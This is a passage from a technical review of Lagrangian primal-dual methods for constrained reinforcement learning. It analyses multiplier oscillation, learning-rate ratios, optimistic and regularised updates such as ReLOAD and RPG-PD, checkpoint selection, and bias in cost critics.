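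Real tasks probably lie between the two cases. A policy that can adjust its route continuously, passing slightly closer to each hazard or further away, has some curvature, while one that has to choose between two distinct behaviours has very little.

### From configured rates to an effective ratio

Even where the model applies, 117 is the wrong value for r, because the policy gets many updates for each update of the multiplier. SafePO's minibatches contain 64 steps, so one pass through 20,000 steps of data makes about 313 policy updates. If these updates all moved the policy in the same direction, they would add up to a policy rate of 0.094 per round, and r would be 0.37.

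With a = c = 1, that change raises ζ from 0.046 to 0.82, so each half-swing is about 1% as large as the one before, instead of 86%. If the updates from two passes agreed perfectly, r would fall below 0.25 and the oscillation would disappear. In practice, the minibatch updates partly cancel and PPO's clipping prevents much of the remaining movement, so the effective ratio lies between these extremes. Baelde argues that the multiplier is still the faster variable, but the default settings alone do not establish this.

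The threshold a²/(4c²) is just as uncertain, because it depends on units. Counting cost in units a tenth as large multiplies c by ten and divides the threshold by a hundred without changing the task. Baelde acknowledges that any comparison of r with the threshold assumes that a/c is around one. Nobody has reported a and c for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and both would change as the policy learns.

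The merged advantage also changes the ratio r, because dividing by 1 + λ shrinks plain gradient steps as λ grows. At λ = 9, the policy moves at a tenth of its configured rate, so r is ten times higher. Oscillation would then be worst on tasks where safety requires giving up a lot of reward.

The configured and effective ratios can differ even in a simple setting. Baelde trained a deep agent on a one-step problem built so that a = c = 1. The agent used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a stored buffer of past experience, and updated its policy with plain gradient steps. The configured learning rates were 0.003 for the policy and 0.1 for the multiplier, a ratio of 33, but the gains Baelde fitted to the recorded runs gave an effective ratio of 58.

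### Adam and delay

SafePO updates the multiplier with Adam, which divides a running mean of past gradients by the square root of a running mean of their squares. For the multiplier, the gradient is the excess with its sign reversed. Adam raises λ by 0.035 per round whether the excess stays at 25 or at 2.5 for many rounds. A plain gradient step would be ten times larger at 25 than at 2.5.

The steps do shrink when the excess falls during a run, because at Adam's usual settings the running mean of squares spans about 1,000 rounds, which is longer than OmniSafe's 500-round example. A run that starts with a very large excess will therefore take smaller multiplier steps later. Near the solution, Adam behaves roughly like a plain update whose rate is 0.035 divided by the typical size of past excesses. If that size is 10, the multiplier's rate is 0.0035, and the configured ratio of 117 becomes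 12 before the other corrections.

Adam also adds a delay, because at its usual settings the gradients in its running mean are nine updates old on average. The multiplier therefore responds to the cost of an earlier policy, which weakens the damping. In the scalar loop, a delay of D updates reduces the damping as much as lowering a by D η_λ c². With a = c = 1 and an effective multiplier rate of 0.035, a delay of nine updates removes about a third of the damping.

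Baelde's deep agent shows the effect of delay. Its multiplier responded to the cost averaged over the last ten steps, and this averaging lowered ζ from 0.063 to 0.034. Averaging over ten steps introduces a mean delay of 4.5 steps, for which the formula above gives almost exactly the same reduction.

By comparison, OmniSafe's 50-episode cost window is a minor problem. With 20 episodes per round, the average episode in the window is 0.8 rounds old. The order of the two updates makes a similarly small difference of one round. SafePO uses Adam for a smooth update, according to its documentation, but the smoothing probably reduces damping more than OmniSafe's window does.

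### The theorem's step beside the default

The default multiplier rate of 0.035 is about 73 times the step that the NPG-PD theorem sets for 1,750 rounds at γ = 0.99. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the theorem's step multiplies a discounted excess, while the libraries use the cost of a whole episode. If cost arises evenly over 1,000 steps, the episode cost is ten times the discounted cost.

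The next table compares the rules, assuming that episode cost stays at 50, against a limit of 25, while the multiplier rises. It includes two feedback controllers, the default in FSRL and the one that Spoor and colleagues tested. Both set λ partly from the accumulated excess cost, and the table shows only that part of their response.

| Rule | Configured step size | Change in λ per round | Rounds to raise λ from 0 to 1 |
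|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem, T = 1,750 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 | 840 |
| Spoor and colleagues' controller | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| FSRL's default controller | 0.0005 | 0.0125 | 80 |
| Adam, as in SafePO | 0.035 | 0.035 | 29 |
| Plain gradient step | 0.035 | 0.875 | 2 |

The theorem and FSRL use the same configured step size, but FSRL's multiplier moves ten times as fast. SafePO's rule moves the multiplier about 29 times as fast as the theorem's, and a plain gradient step with SafePO's learning rate would move it about 730 times as fast. OmniSafe users can switch between the last two rows by changing the optimiser's name in the configuration, but they then need to choose the learning rate again.

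### Why practitioners accept a fast multiplier

A slow multiplier leaves the policy over its limit for longer, which Baelde gives as the reason for the fast defaults. The size of the problem depends on the length of training. For OmniSafe's example of 500 rounds, the theorem's formula gives a step of about 0.0009. Even if the cost stayed at twice the limit throughout, λ would only reach about 1.1 by the end. If the right value of λ for the task were 3, the run would end long before λ reached it. This problem doesn't arise in proofs that let the number of rounds grow without limit.

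Some results from Spoor and colleagues are consistent with a multiplier that rose too slowly. On the task where a simple robot drives to goals under a cost limit of 10, their controller with gains of 0.0001 ended at an average cost of 27.5, while the ordinary gradient rule ended at 9.1. Under a limit of 25, the figures were 30.8 and 25.5. On other tasks, the controller ended at a lower cost than the gradient rule. When the robot had to push a box under a limit of 25, for example, the controller ended at 20.4 and the gradient rule at 25.4. The two methods also differ in more than speed, so these results are weak evidence about the learning rate.

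Ray and colleagues also had a limited number of multiplier updates when they introduced PPO-Lagrangian. For the two simpler robots, they trained for 10 million steps in rounds of 30,000, which allowed 333 updates. They tuned the settings of each class of algorithm by hand. Averaged over 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian finished with 2.6% of the violation of unconstrained PPO and 24% of its return. These figures were measured at the end of training, when a multiplier that overshot early had had time to come back down. Tuning against them would favour a fast multiplier and would take early swings into account only if they lasted until the end of training.

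OmniSafe's guide warns that a large learning rate or starting value for the multiplier can lead to low reward, and that small ones can lead to violations. The table for the scalar loop shows the same trade-off. At r = 117 the cost meets its limit much sooner than at r = 1, but the multiplier overshoots elevenfold and the policy stays needlessly safe for a long time.

There is also direct evidence that a faster multiplier can reduce oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), who introduced the controller that both FSRL and Spoor and colleagues use, varied the gain that corresponds to η_λ. Baelde reports that the oscillations in cost shrank and then vanished as the gain rose. Baelde calls this an unresolved puzzle and conjectures that the disturbances come from the policy's own improvement, which would give them a fixed range of frequencies. Raising η_λ raises the loop's natural frequency,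 which would eventually leave that range. The oscillation should then be worst at an intermediate gain, but Baelde has not run the experiment.

Part of the conflict may arise because Baelde's amplification result is about the multiplier, while the experiment measured the cost. In the scalar loop, a disturbance much slower than the natural frequency changes the excess by an amount proportional to 1/η_λ, because a faster multiplier corrects it sooner. The multiplier may have to move a lot to keep the cost steady. If only the cost matters, a fast multiplier may work well when conditions drift slowly and badly when the cost measurements are noisy.

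### What can be predicted and what needs tuning

In the scalar loop, the multiplier should peak about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, and the period should be proportional to 1/√(η_θ η_λ), so quadrupling the multiplier's learning rate should halve the period. Both predictions can be checked against a training log. If the period does not change with the learning rate, the oscillation has a source outside this loop, and changing the ratio of the learning rates is unlikely to stop it. Baelde's main result concerns one such source, a periodic mismatch between the two cost estimates, though it also requires a loop that can oscillate.

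If the period does respond, the model implies that the two rates should be closer together. Lowering η_λ does this but prolongs the initial violation. Raising η_θ also makes the swings die out sooner, but PPO limits how far the policy can usefully move in one round. Calculating the rate from the model requires a and c, which vary between tasks, and the NPG-PD formula gives a multiplier that changes too slowly for most training budgets. For now, the rate still has to be found by a sweep on each task, which should score the cost over all of training as well as at the end.

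## Averaged policies and the policy left at the end of training

NPG-PD's theorem bounds the average reward and cost of all the policies produced during training, but users keep only the last one. Better learning rates do not necessarily close the gap between the average and the last policy, because in some simple problems the average converges to the solution while the individual policies circle it forever.

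### What the theorem averages

To deploy the theorem's averaged policy, a user would store the policy from every round, then draw one of the T stored policies at random before each episode and follow it to the end. The theorem bounds this mixture's expected reward and cost, which are the averages over the T policies.

A single policy can also attain these averages. Its occupancy measure, or table of visits, is the average of the T stored policies' tables. In each state, it averages the stored policies' action probabilities, weighting each by how often that stored policy visits the state.

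Averaging policies' action probabilities can give a policy that behaves differently from the mixture, unless each policy is weighted by how often it visits the state. Suppose policy A always enters a yard and takes a hazardous shortcut across it, while policy B never enters the yard but would walk around the edge if it did. An equal mixture of the two takes the shortcut in half of all episodes. Averaging their action probabilities without weights gives a policy that enters the yard half the time and, once inside, takes the shortcut half the time, so it takes the shortcut in a quarter of all episodes. With the weights, only A's behaviour counts inside the yard, because B never goes there, so the averaged policy takes the shortcut in half of all episodes, as the mixture does.

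Nobody can write out such a table for a neural network with a large state space. Averaging the networks' weights is easy, but it produces a different policy, as Ding and Zhang showed for policy parameters in general using a small CMDP. For example, a network with one hidden unit and output v·tanh(ws) for input s computes the same function with weights v = 2, w = 1 as with v = −2, w = −1. Averaging these weights gives v = w = 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

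*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) tested weight averaging on a two-state problem in which one action earns reward and the agent may take it at most half the time. A tabular policy oscillated, but its running average converged. For a network policy with 16 hidden units, the averaged weights did not converge to the solution.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* gives two practical objections to mixtures: they take memory to store, and they satisfy the constraint only on average over the random draw. The memory needed depends on the size of the policy. A network with 60 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs has about 8,200 weights, so all 500 policies from OmniSafe's example run would fit in about 16 megabytes. For a language model with seven billion weights, 500 copies would take about 7 terabytes.

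The second objection depends on how often the program draws a policy from the mixture. If it draws before every episode, the mixture satisfies the constraint in the same sense as any other policy, because a CMDP limits only expected cost. The best permitted policy in the robot example also drives through the hazards in 37.5% of episodes. But the mixture's safe policies offset its unsafe ones, so if a company draws one policy per robot and leaves it installed, some robots may exceed the limit in every episode. The mixture also gives the untrained policies from the first rounds as much weight as those from the last rounds.

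### A game in which only the average converges

The robot example can be rewritten as a very simple game. Let x be the share of episodes in which the robot drives straight through, minus the optimal 0.375, and let y be λ minus the optimal 0.2. The Lagrangian then becomes

L = 15 − 40xy

Policy updates push this expression up, and multiplier updates push it down. Apart from the constants, this is the standard game min over x, max over y of xy, whose solution is x = y = 0. It is also the scalar loop with no curvature.

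Gradient descent-ascent changes both variables at once with a step size η:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η y_k

y_{k+1} = y_k + η x_k

Squaring the two lines and adding them cancels the cross terms, so each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². Every step moves the pair further from the solution, however small η is. With a step size of 1/√K, K steps multiply the squared distance by (1 + 1/K)^K, which is close to e. At K = 10,000, the pair has gone around the solution about 16 times and ended 1.65 times as far away as it started.

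The averages of x and y, by contrast, end up close to zero. Each step changes x by −ηy, so the sum of all the y values equals the total change in x divided by η, apart from the sign. The total change in x cannot exceed the starting distance plus the final distance, or 2.65 times the starting distance. Dividing by ηK = 100 puts the average of y within 0.027 starting distances of zero, and the same argument applies to x. A longer run improves only the averages. At K = 1,000,000, the last pair is still 1.65 times as far from zero as at the start, while the bound on each average falls to 0.0027 starting distances.

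The outward spiral depends on updating both variables at once. OmniSafe updates the multiplier first, then updates the policy using the new value. In this game, that order keeps the pair circling at a roughly constant distance from the solution instead of moving away, but the final policy still depends on when the run stops.

### Why a run cannot stop at an arbitrary step

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show the same problem in a small CMDP. From a base, an agent can go to either of two sites, and at a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and it earns reward for time at the base. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, which divides the time equally among the three places.

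This problem has two constraints, each with a multiplier that rewards the agent for time at one of the two sites. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent's best policy is to return to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. If the multiplier for the first site is above 1 and is the larger of the two, the best policy is to go to that site and stay forever. All of these policies break at least one constraint. When both multipliers equal 1, their optimal value, the agent gets the same reward everywhere, so every policy is equally good. The optimal multipliers therefore give no information about which policy is optimal.

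Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common. An unconstrained decision problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but the optimal policy in a CMDP often has to randomise. When it does, at least one deterministic policy must have the same Lagrangian value at λ*, and maximising the Lagrangian alone does not favour the policy that respects the limit. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, the algorithm's policies do approach the solution.

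The theorem applies to an agent that keeps acting while its multipliers change. If the agent always follows a policy that is optimal for the current multipliers, its long-run averages satisfy every constraint with probability one, and its reward falls short of the optimum by at most η_λB²/2, where B bounds how far a single step's signal can be from its requirement. The theorem assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that measurements are unbiased. Its guarantees do not cover the policy in use at any particular step.

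An ordinary primal-dual method, run on the three-place problem for 400,000 rollouts of ten steps each, produced a policy that kept switching between extremes. In one switch, the multiplier for a place passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy did not start staying there until about rollout 390,000, because it had to relearn that behaviour. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime. The average over the run satisfied the constraints, but the individual policies did not.

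Their alternative updates the multiplier λ after training. During training, the policy receives λ as an input along with the state, and learns the best behaviour for every value in a range. The program samples these values instead of computing them with an update rule. During deployment, λ starts at zero. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, measures how far it is from its requirements, updates λ and continues, so λ records the accumulated shortfall. In the earlier example, the robot would drive through the hazards until λ passed 0.2, then go around them until λ fell below 0.2 again.

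Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested this on an agent that moved in a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met the four requirements. The test was fairly easy, since the requirements took up only half of the agent's time and there was no separate reward to maximise. The policy was a weighted sum of fixed functions, not a deep network.

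The method also has drawbacks. The agent has to measure its own cost after deployment, which may be impossible if cost comes from a simulator or a human label. Training must succeed at every multiplier the agent might later reach. The guarantee covers only long-run averages, and an agent that starts with λ = 0 begins by ignoring the constraint. A higher starting λ would make the early period safer but lose some reward.

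### ReLOAD and the optimistic update

Moskovitz and his co-authors wanted the final policy itself to converge. They began with a simulated two-legged walker that had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several random seeds, but in a single run the agent alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned little reward. Its behaviour at the end depended on where in this cycle training stopped.

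The oscillation was largely absent when the limit was extreme. If the limit is close to the lowest achievable cost, the multiplier only rises and the agent ends up optimizing only cost. If the limit is close to the highest possible cost, the multiplier falls to zero and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the limits in one benchmark, the Real-World RL suite, had been set to extreme values to avoid oscillation. Good results on such a benchmark are weak evidence that a method's last policy converges.

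ReLOAD changes the gradient that each player uses. Instead of the current gradient g_k, it uses

2g_k − g_{k−1}

The optimistic gradient update adds the most recent change in the gradient to the current gradient. It is called optimistic because it relies on the next change being similar. In the game xy, the ordinary gradient is always at right angles to the direction of the solution, and the added term bends the path inwards.

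A lemma in the paper proves that changing only the multiplier's update, which would be convenient for practitioners, isn't enough to guarantee convergence in general. In the game xy, if only one player is optimistic, the distance from the solution still grows for every positive step size η. The growth is very slow, however. An eigenvalue calculation shows that the squared distance grows by a factor of about 1 + η⁴ per step, compared with 1 + η² when neither player is optimistic. The players therefore circle the solution at an almost constant distance, and a little curvature in a real task could be enough to make them converge.

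The next table shows how far the last pair is from the solution, as a multiple of the starting distance.

| Update rule | 10,000 steps of size 0.01 | 1,000 steps of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients, both variables at once | 1.65 | 145 |
| Ordinary gradients, one variable after the other | about 1 | about 1 |
| One optimistic player | about 1 | slightly above 1 |
| Two optimistic players | 0.61 | 0.006 |

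Even when both players use optimistic updates, they cover less than half of the distance in 10,000 steps with the small step size that suits averaging. Their advantage is that they can use a larger constant step size, which works very badly with ordinary gradients.

### From the theorem to neural networks

The convergence theorem for ReLOAD assumes that the policy player updates the occupancy measure. This makes the Lagrangian linear in each player's variable, and the last pair of iterates converges for any constant step size between 0 and 1/2. The paper also proves a geometric rate, but only for problems with a form of curvature that the CMDP Lagrangian lacks, so the theorem gives no convergence rate for CMDPs.

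The neural version differs from this setting in several ways. It updates the weights of a policy network, which makes the problem non-convex, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory for that case. It replaces the exact policy step with several gradient steps and a penalty for moving too far from the old policy. On the larger tasks, it also squashes the multiplier to between 0 and 1 and reduces both learning rates during training.

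Optimism also needs both gradients to be computed on the same data. In deep training, the previous gradient came from a different batch of states, so the difference between the two gradients reflects the change in the batch as well as the change in the players. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous networks and evaluates both the previous and current networks on the current batch. This made little difference in the two-state problem, where every batch covers much the same states. But on a two-joint arm with a speed limit, an agent that subtracted the old gradient scored 22, compared with 938 for ReLOAD.

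The method is sensitive to critic errors because each update depends on a difference between two estimates. In the two-state problem, the final distance from the solution rose sharply as the critic's average error increased.

The paper's main test used five control tasks, selected because standard agents oscillate on them, and eight seeds for every agent. The first two tasks in the table use IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm that collects data on many machines in parallel, and the other three use DMPO, which learns from stored experience. The weighted reward is the task reward minus the product of the constraint violation and an estimate of the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

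| Task and limited quantity | Task reward: ordinary / ReLOAD | Violation: ordinary / ReLOAD | Weighted reward: ordinary / ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, height | 361 / 592 | 5.5 / 38.8 | 355 / 549 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm), speed | 450 / 962 | 117 / 210 | 437 / 938 |
| Walker, speed | 441 / 569 | 151 / 153 | 196 / 321 |
| Quadruped, joint torque | 567 / 768 | 558 / 615 | −255 / −137 |
| Humanoid, height | 686 / 650 | 577 / 521 | 93 / 114 |

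ReLOAD had the higher weighted reward on all five tasks, but also the larger violation on four of them. Most of its advantage came from higher task reward. On the arm task, judging by the published figures, the penalty was about 0.11 per unit of violation, so ReLOAD's extra 92 units lowered its weighted reward by only about 10 points. A designer who treats the limit as strict might prefer the ordinary agent on that task.

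The evidence is also stronger on some tasks than on others. The two humanoid scores differ by much less than their standard errors of 77 and 44. On the speed-limited walker, a feedback controller for the multiplier scored 300 (standard error 19), close to ReLOAD's 321 (standard error 49). The change is clearer on the height-limited walker, which learned under ReLOAD to move forward in a kneeling walk, a compromise that the oscillating agent usually failed to reach. Learning curves from single runs also show much smaller swings under ReLOAD. The experiments support the claim that optimism damps oscillation in deep networks, but the average violations in the table are all above zero, whereas a policy that had settled exactly at its limit would have no violation.

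The same experiments included agents trained at a fixed multiplier, set to the average of the final values from earlier runs. On the speed-limited walker, this agent's violation was 502, more than three times that of the ordinary agent, and on the humanoid it earned no reward. Errors in the estimated multiplier could explain part of this, but the result is still what one would expect if the correct multiplier does not determine the correct policy.

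On the Real-World RL suite, ReLOAD did best where the constraint was hardest to satisfy. For the quadruped at the hardest setting, its violation was 6, compared with 453 for a baseline with a tuned fixed multiplier. At easier settings, the baselines often did better. On the cart-and-pole task with the loosest limit, ReLOAD's violation was 77 and every baseline's was below 1. The baselines use a different underlying algorithm, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of optimism.

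### Regularised and optimistic policy gradients

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence rates for two methods that work directly with policies. Each uses one constant step size for both the policy and the multiplier, so neither requires updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy.

The regularised method, RPG-PD, adds curvature to the Lagrangian. It rewards the policy for randomness and penalises large multipliers, with a coefficient τ that sets the strength of both terms. The multiplier's update becomes

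λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C(π) − d), clipped to a fixed interval

In the game xy, shrinking both variables by a fraction ητ at each step makes the pair converge if η is small enough compared with τ. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the pair's distance from the origin falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value after 10,000 steps.

In a CMDP, the extra terms also move the solution. The multiplier stops changing when the excess equals τλ instead of zero, so the method settles slightly over the limit whenever λ is positive. A smaller τ reduces this error but also weakens the damping. With τ proportional to ε² and the step size proportional to ε⁴, the theorem gives an error of ε after about 1/ε⁶ rounds. Training against a slightly stricter limit can remove the remaining violation.

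The optimistic method, OPG-PD, keeps the original Lagrangian. In each round it uses the previous gradient to predict the next policy and multiplier, computes the gradient at the predicted point, and uses that gradient to take a step from the point before the prediction. The distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per round if all optimal policies visit the states with the same frequencies and every state can be a starting state.

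The constant factor can be extremely close to one. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows a step size of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Ding, Wei and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 in their experiment, more than the theorem allows for any problem with three or more actions. As with NPG-PD, the algorithm can be useful even when the constant is uninformative.

That experiment compared four tabular methods at the same step size. NPG-PD oscillated, and its last policy broke the constraint. OPG-PD hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward. RPG-PD, with τ = 0.08, oscillated at first and then settled at a slightly lower reward. The controller of Stooke and colleagues was also steady, but its reward was much lower. The paper reports that RPG-PD and OPG-PD both met the constraint at the end, and for RPG-PD the formula above gives an excess of only 0.08 times the multiplier. Each method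 might do better at a different step size, so these results are a weak basis for ranking them.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* improves on the regularised rate. It starts from dual descent, which nearly solves the policy problem with an entropy bonus before each multiplier update. The bonus makes the best policy unique at each multiplier, which removes the ties that cause trouble in the three-place example. The paper then shows that the method still converges with a single policy update per multiplier update, but at a slower rate. The next table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem.

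| Method | What converges | Policy gradients needed for error ε | Extra work to halve ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | Average | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Dual descent with regularised multiplier | Last policy | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Single policy update, good initial policy | Last policy | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times |
| Single policy update | Last policy | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| RPG-PD | Last policy | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |

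A good initial policy here means one that nearly solves the policy problem for the first multiplier. With the same initial policy, making two policy updates per multiplier update instead of one lowers the exponent from 3.5 to 2.75. This version of the theory is more relevant to practice than the one-for-one version, because PPO also takes many policy steps per multiplier update. The resemblance is limited, since the theorem's updates use exact values.

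These rates are for tabular policies. Both papers extend their results to log-linear policies, which choose actions from a weighted sum of fixed features, but the features have to represent the values very accurately. To reach an error of ε, RPG-PD requires an approximation error of order ε⁸, and the newer analysis requires order ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴.

### Selecting a checkpoint

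A simpler substitute is to save the policy at regular intervals, evaluate each checkpoint, and keep the one with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraint. This works with any training algorithm and avoids deploying the final policy regardless of where in an oscillation training stopped.

Checkpoint selection can only choose from the policies that training visited. If the robot's policy switches abruptly between its two routes, the best permitted checkpoint goes around the hazards and earns 12, although a mixture could earn 15. In the three-place problem, an algorithm that switches between the extreme policies produces no permitted checkpoint. A policy that changes gradually will cross the cost limit during each swing, but its reward at that point may be far below the best possible for that cost.

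The averaged theorem does not fill this gap. It implies that the sum of the reward gap and the weighted excess is small in at least one round, but a policy that is much safer than necessary can make that sum small, or even negative, while earning too little reward.

Choosing a checkpoint by its measured cost also introduces a selection effect, because noise makes some unsafe checkpoints appear to meet the limit. Suppose a run saves 100 checkpoints that all have a true average cost of 30 against a limit of 25, and that the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30. An evaluation of 20 episodes then has a standard error of 6.7, so about 23 of the 100 checkpoints will appear to meet the limit. Testing the chosen checkpoint on 500 new episodes reduces the standard error to 1.3 and would almost certainly reveal the violation. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the test takes 500,000 steps,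 or 5% of a run of 10 million.

Mixing two checkpoints can recover much of what a single one loses. With one constraint, the best mixture of any set of stored policies needs at most two of them, because each policy is a point on a plane of cost and reward, and the best permitted mixture lies on a line between two points. In the robot example, mixing one checkpoint for each route recovers the full reward of 15. If the evaluations are accurate and the full mixture of all T policies is within the limit, the best pair earns at least as much reward as the full mixture. The user then stores two networks instead of hundreds, but must still pick one at random before each episode.

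## Exact gradients and the estimates that deep training uses

Most of the convergence theorems assume exact costs and advantages, but deep implementations estimate them. Some of the estimation errors are random and cancel out as data accumulate, while others are in the same direction every round, so longer training doesn't remove them.

### What replaces the exact step

NPG-PD updates the policy with the natural gradient, which adjusts the ordinary gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. PPO-Lagrangian differs from this exact update in several ways.

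| Replacement | Effect on the update | Does more data per round remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled episodes | Random error in the measured rewards and costs | Yes |
| Two learned critics | Systematic error where a network fits badly or lags behind the policy | Only in part |
| Normalised advantages | A different scale for the multiplier | No |
| Clipped updates over several passes | Later passes use data from a policy that has already changed, and clipped samples stop contributing | No |
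| Adaptive optimiser (Adam) | A separate rescaling of each parameter's step, which changes the direction of the update | No |

Normalisation changes what the multiplier means. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. If a program does this separately for reward and cost, with standard deviations s_R and s_C, the policy follows

A_R/s_R − λ A_C/s_C, which is proportional to A_R − λ (s_R/s_C) A_C

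The effective weight on cost is then λ s_R/s_C. With s_R = 2 and s_C = 0.5, a multiplier of 1 gives an effective weight of 4. If costs become rarer during training, s_C shrinks and the effective weight rises even if λ stays the same. The multiplier can compensate, because it keeps changing until the measured cost meets the limit. But its final value no longer gives the reward gained per unit of permitted cost, and the theorem's bound on λ no longer limits the effective weight.

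### Noise and bias in the sample-based theorem

Ding and colleagues give a version of NPG-PD that needs no exact values. To estimate one advantage, the program runs the current policy, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ, and records the state and action where it stops. From there it runs the policy again under the same stopping rule and adds up the rewards and costs without discounting. It then returns to the recorded state, draws a fresh action from the policy and repeats the run. The difference between the two sums estimates the advantage.

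The random stopping replaces discounting. A run is still going after t steps with probability γ^t, so its undiscounted sum is an unbiased estimate of the discounted total, but a very noisy one. If the cost is 0.025 at every step and γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 2.5. The sum from a single run also has a standard deviation of about 2.5, because the standard deviation of a run's length is about equal to its mean. The algorithm uses one run for each multiplier update.

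The sampler needs three runs for each advantage estimate, and at γ = 0.99 each run lasts 100 steps on average. A batch of 20,000 steps would therefore give about 67 estimates, whereas PPO's critics give one for every step. The sampler also has to return to a state it has already left, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a real robot. Critics avoid both problems, but they introduce bias.

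The program next fits the natural gradient to these estimates by least squares, using K samples per round and fitting reward and cost separately. In the resulting bound, sampling noise in the policy step adds a term that shrinks as 1/√K. Reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² samples in each of 1/ε² rounds, or 1/ε⁴ trajectories in total. The bias term does not depend on K or the number of rounds.

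A lemma in the paper separates the effects of reward errors and cost errors. Let e_R and e_C be the average error in the fitted reward and cost advantages, ignoring sign, over the states and actions that the best policy visits. If they stay the same in every round, the bound on the average violation is

(a term that shrinks as 1/√T) + ξ e_R + 2e_C/(1−γ)

For γ = 0.99 and a Slater margin of 2.5, the last two terms are 2.5e_R + 200e_C. A cost error counts 80 times as much as a reward error of the same size, and e_C must be below 0.0125 to contribute less than the discounted limit of 2.5. The factor of 200 assumes that the multiplier λ stays at its cap of 80 throughout training. If λ stayed near 1, the same derivation would give about 2.5. The theory is right that cost bias is a danger, but its constants are little help in estimating how much bias a particular run can tolerate.

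The theorem for sampled data also requires that every change to the parameters changes the policy by some minimum amount. Some neural policies meet this condition, but it fails whenever all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, because changing the unit's incoming weights then has no effect on the policy.

Ding and colleagues used this sample-based algorithm in their robot experiments, but the experiments do not test its bound. The robots' actions are continuous, which makes the log|A| in the theorem's constants infinite. The plots show average speed against a limit of 25, while the theorem bounds a discounted total. The experimental section omits the step sizes, the value of K and the cap on the multiplier.

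### Two measures of cost

PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using a discounted estimate of cost, but updates the multiplier using an undiscounted episode total. Baelde explains that the policy update needs a measure of how cost changes with the policy, which a raw total cannot provide, while the multiplier update needs only the amount by which cost is above or below its limit.

A discounted cost limit of 2.5 matches the usual limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode only if cost accrues evenly over time. Otherwise, a policy can satisfy either limit while violating the other.

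| When the policy incurs cost | Episode cost (limit 25) | Discounted cost from the start (limit 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step for the first 20 steps | 20 | 18.2 |
| 1 per step for the last 500 steps | 500 | 0.65 |

The first policy satisfies the episode limit but has seven times the permitted discounted cost. The second has 20 times the permitted episode cost and about a quarter of the permitted discounted cost.

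In PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier still responds to late costs despite this disagreement, because its update uses the episode's total cost. The critic estimates cost from every state the policy visits, so its estimates reflect a late cost in the states shortly before it, but they leave out most of the effect of an early decision on a much later cost.

Suppose a robot chooses between two doors at the start of an episode. One door gives an immediate extra reward of 1 but leads to a corridor where the robot incurs a cost of 30 about 500 steps later. On undiscounted totals, the robot should avoid that door once the multiplier λ exceeds 1/30, or 0.033. The critic discounts the cost of 30 to about 0.2, so the policy does not change its choice until λ exceeds 5. λ will rise past 5 because the measured cost stays above the limit until the robot switches doors. But that value of λ also applies to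 all nearby hazards, and the robot will give up far more reward to avoid them than the limit requires.

A run with this split can therefore settle at its limit without finding the best policy within it. Raising the critic's discount factor brings the two measures closer but makes the critic's targets noisier.

The mismatch also stops the λ_t terms in the convergence proof from cancelling. Write Ĵ_C for the cost that the policy step uses and J_C for the cost that the multiplier step uses. The sum of the two regret inequalities then contains an extra term, the average over rounds of

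λ_t [ (Ĵ_C(π_t) − J_C(π_t)) − (Ĵ_C(π*) − J_C(π*)) ]

The term is zero if the two measures differ by the same amount for every policy, because the policy step depends only on differences in cost between policies. If the gap varies across policies, the term can be negative, which weakens the guarantee in proportion to the multiplier. Ding and colleagues' sampler avoids this problem because both of its updates estimate the same discounted total.

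### Cost critics that estimate too low

PPO discards each batch of experience after one round. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic store experience and reuse it many times, which is attractive when every step on a real system carries a risk. Ding and colleagues list the reuse of off-policy data as a question their theory leaves open.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that this reuse makes the cost critic underestimate costs. Whenever λ is positive, the policy moves towards actions with low estimated costs, which tend to be actions whose estimates are too low by chance. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 5, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 1.9 on average, although the true cost of every action is 5.

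The critic then spreads the error because its target for each step is the observed cost plus γ times its own estimate for the next step. If each next-step estimate adds a further 0.01 to the shortfall, the total reaches about 1 at γ = 0.99, which is 40% of a discounted limit of 2.5. Stored data worsen the error because they come from older policies and cover the current policy's actions less well.

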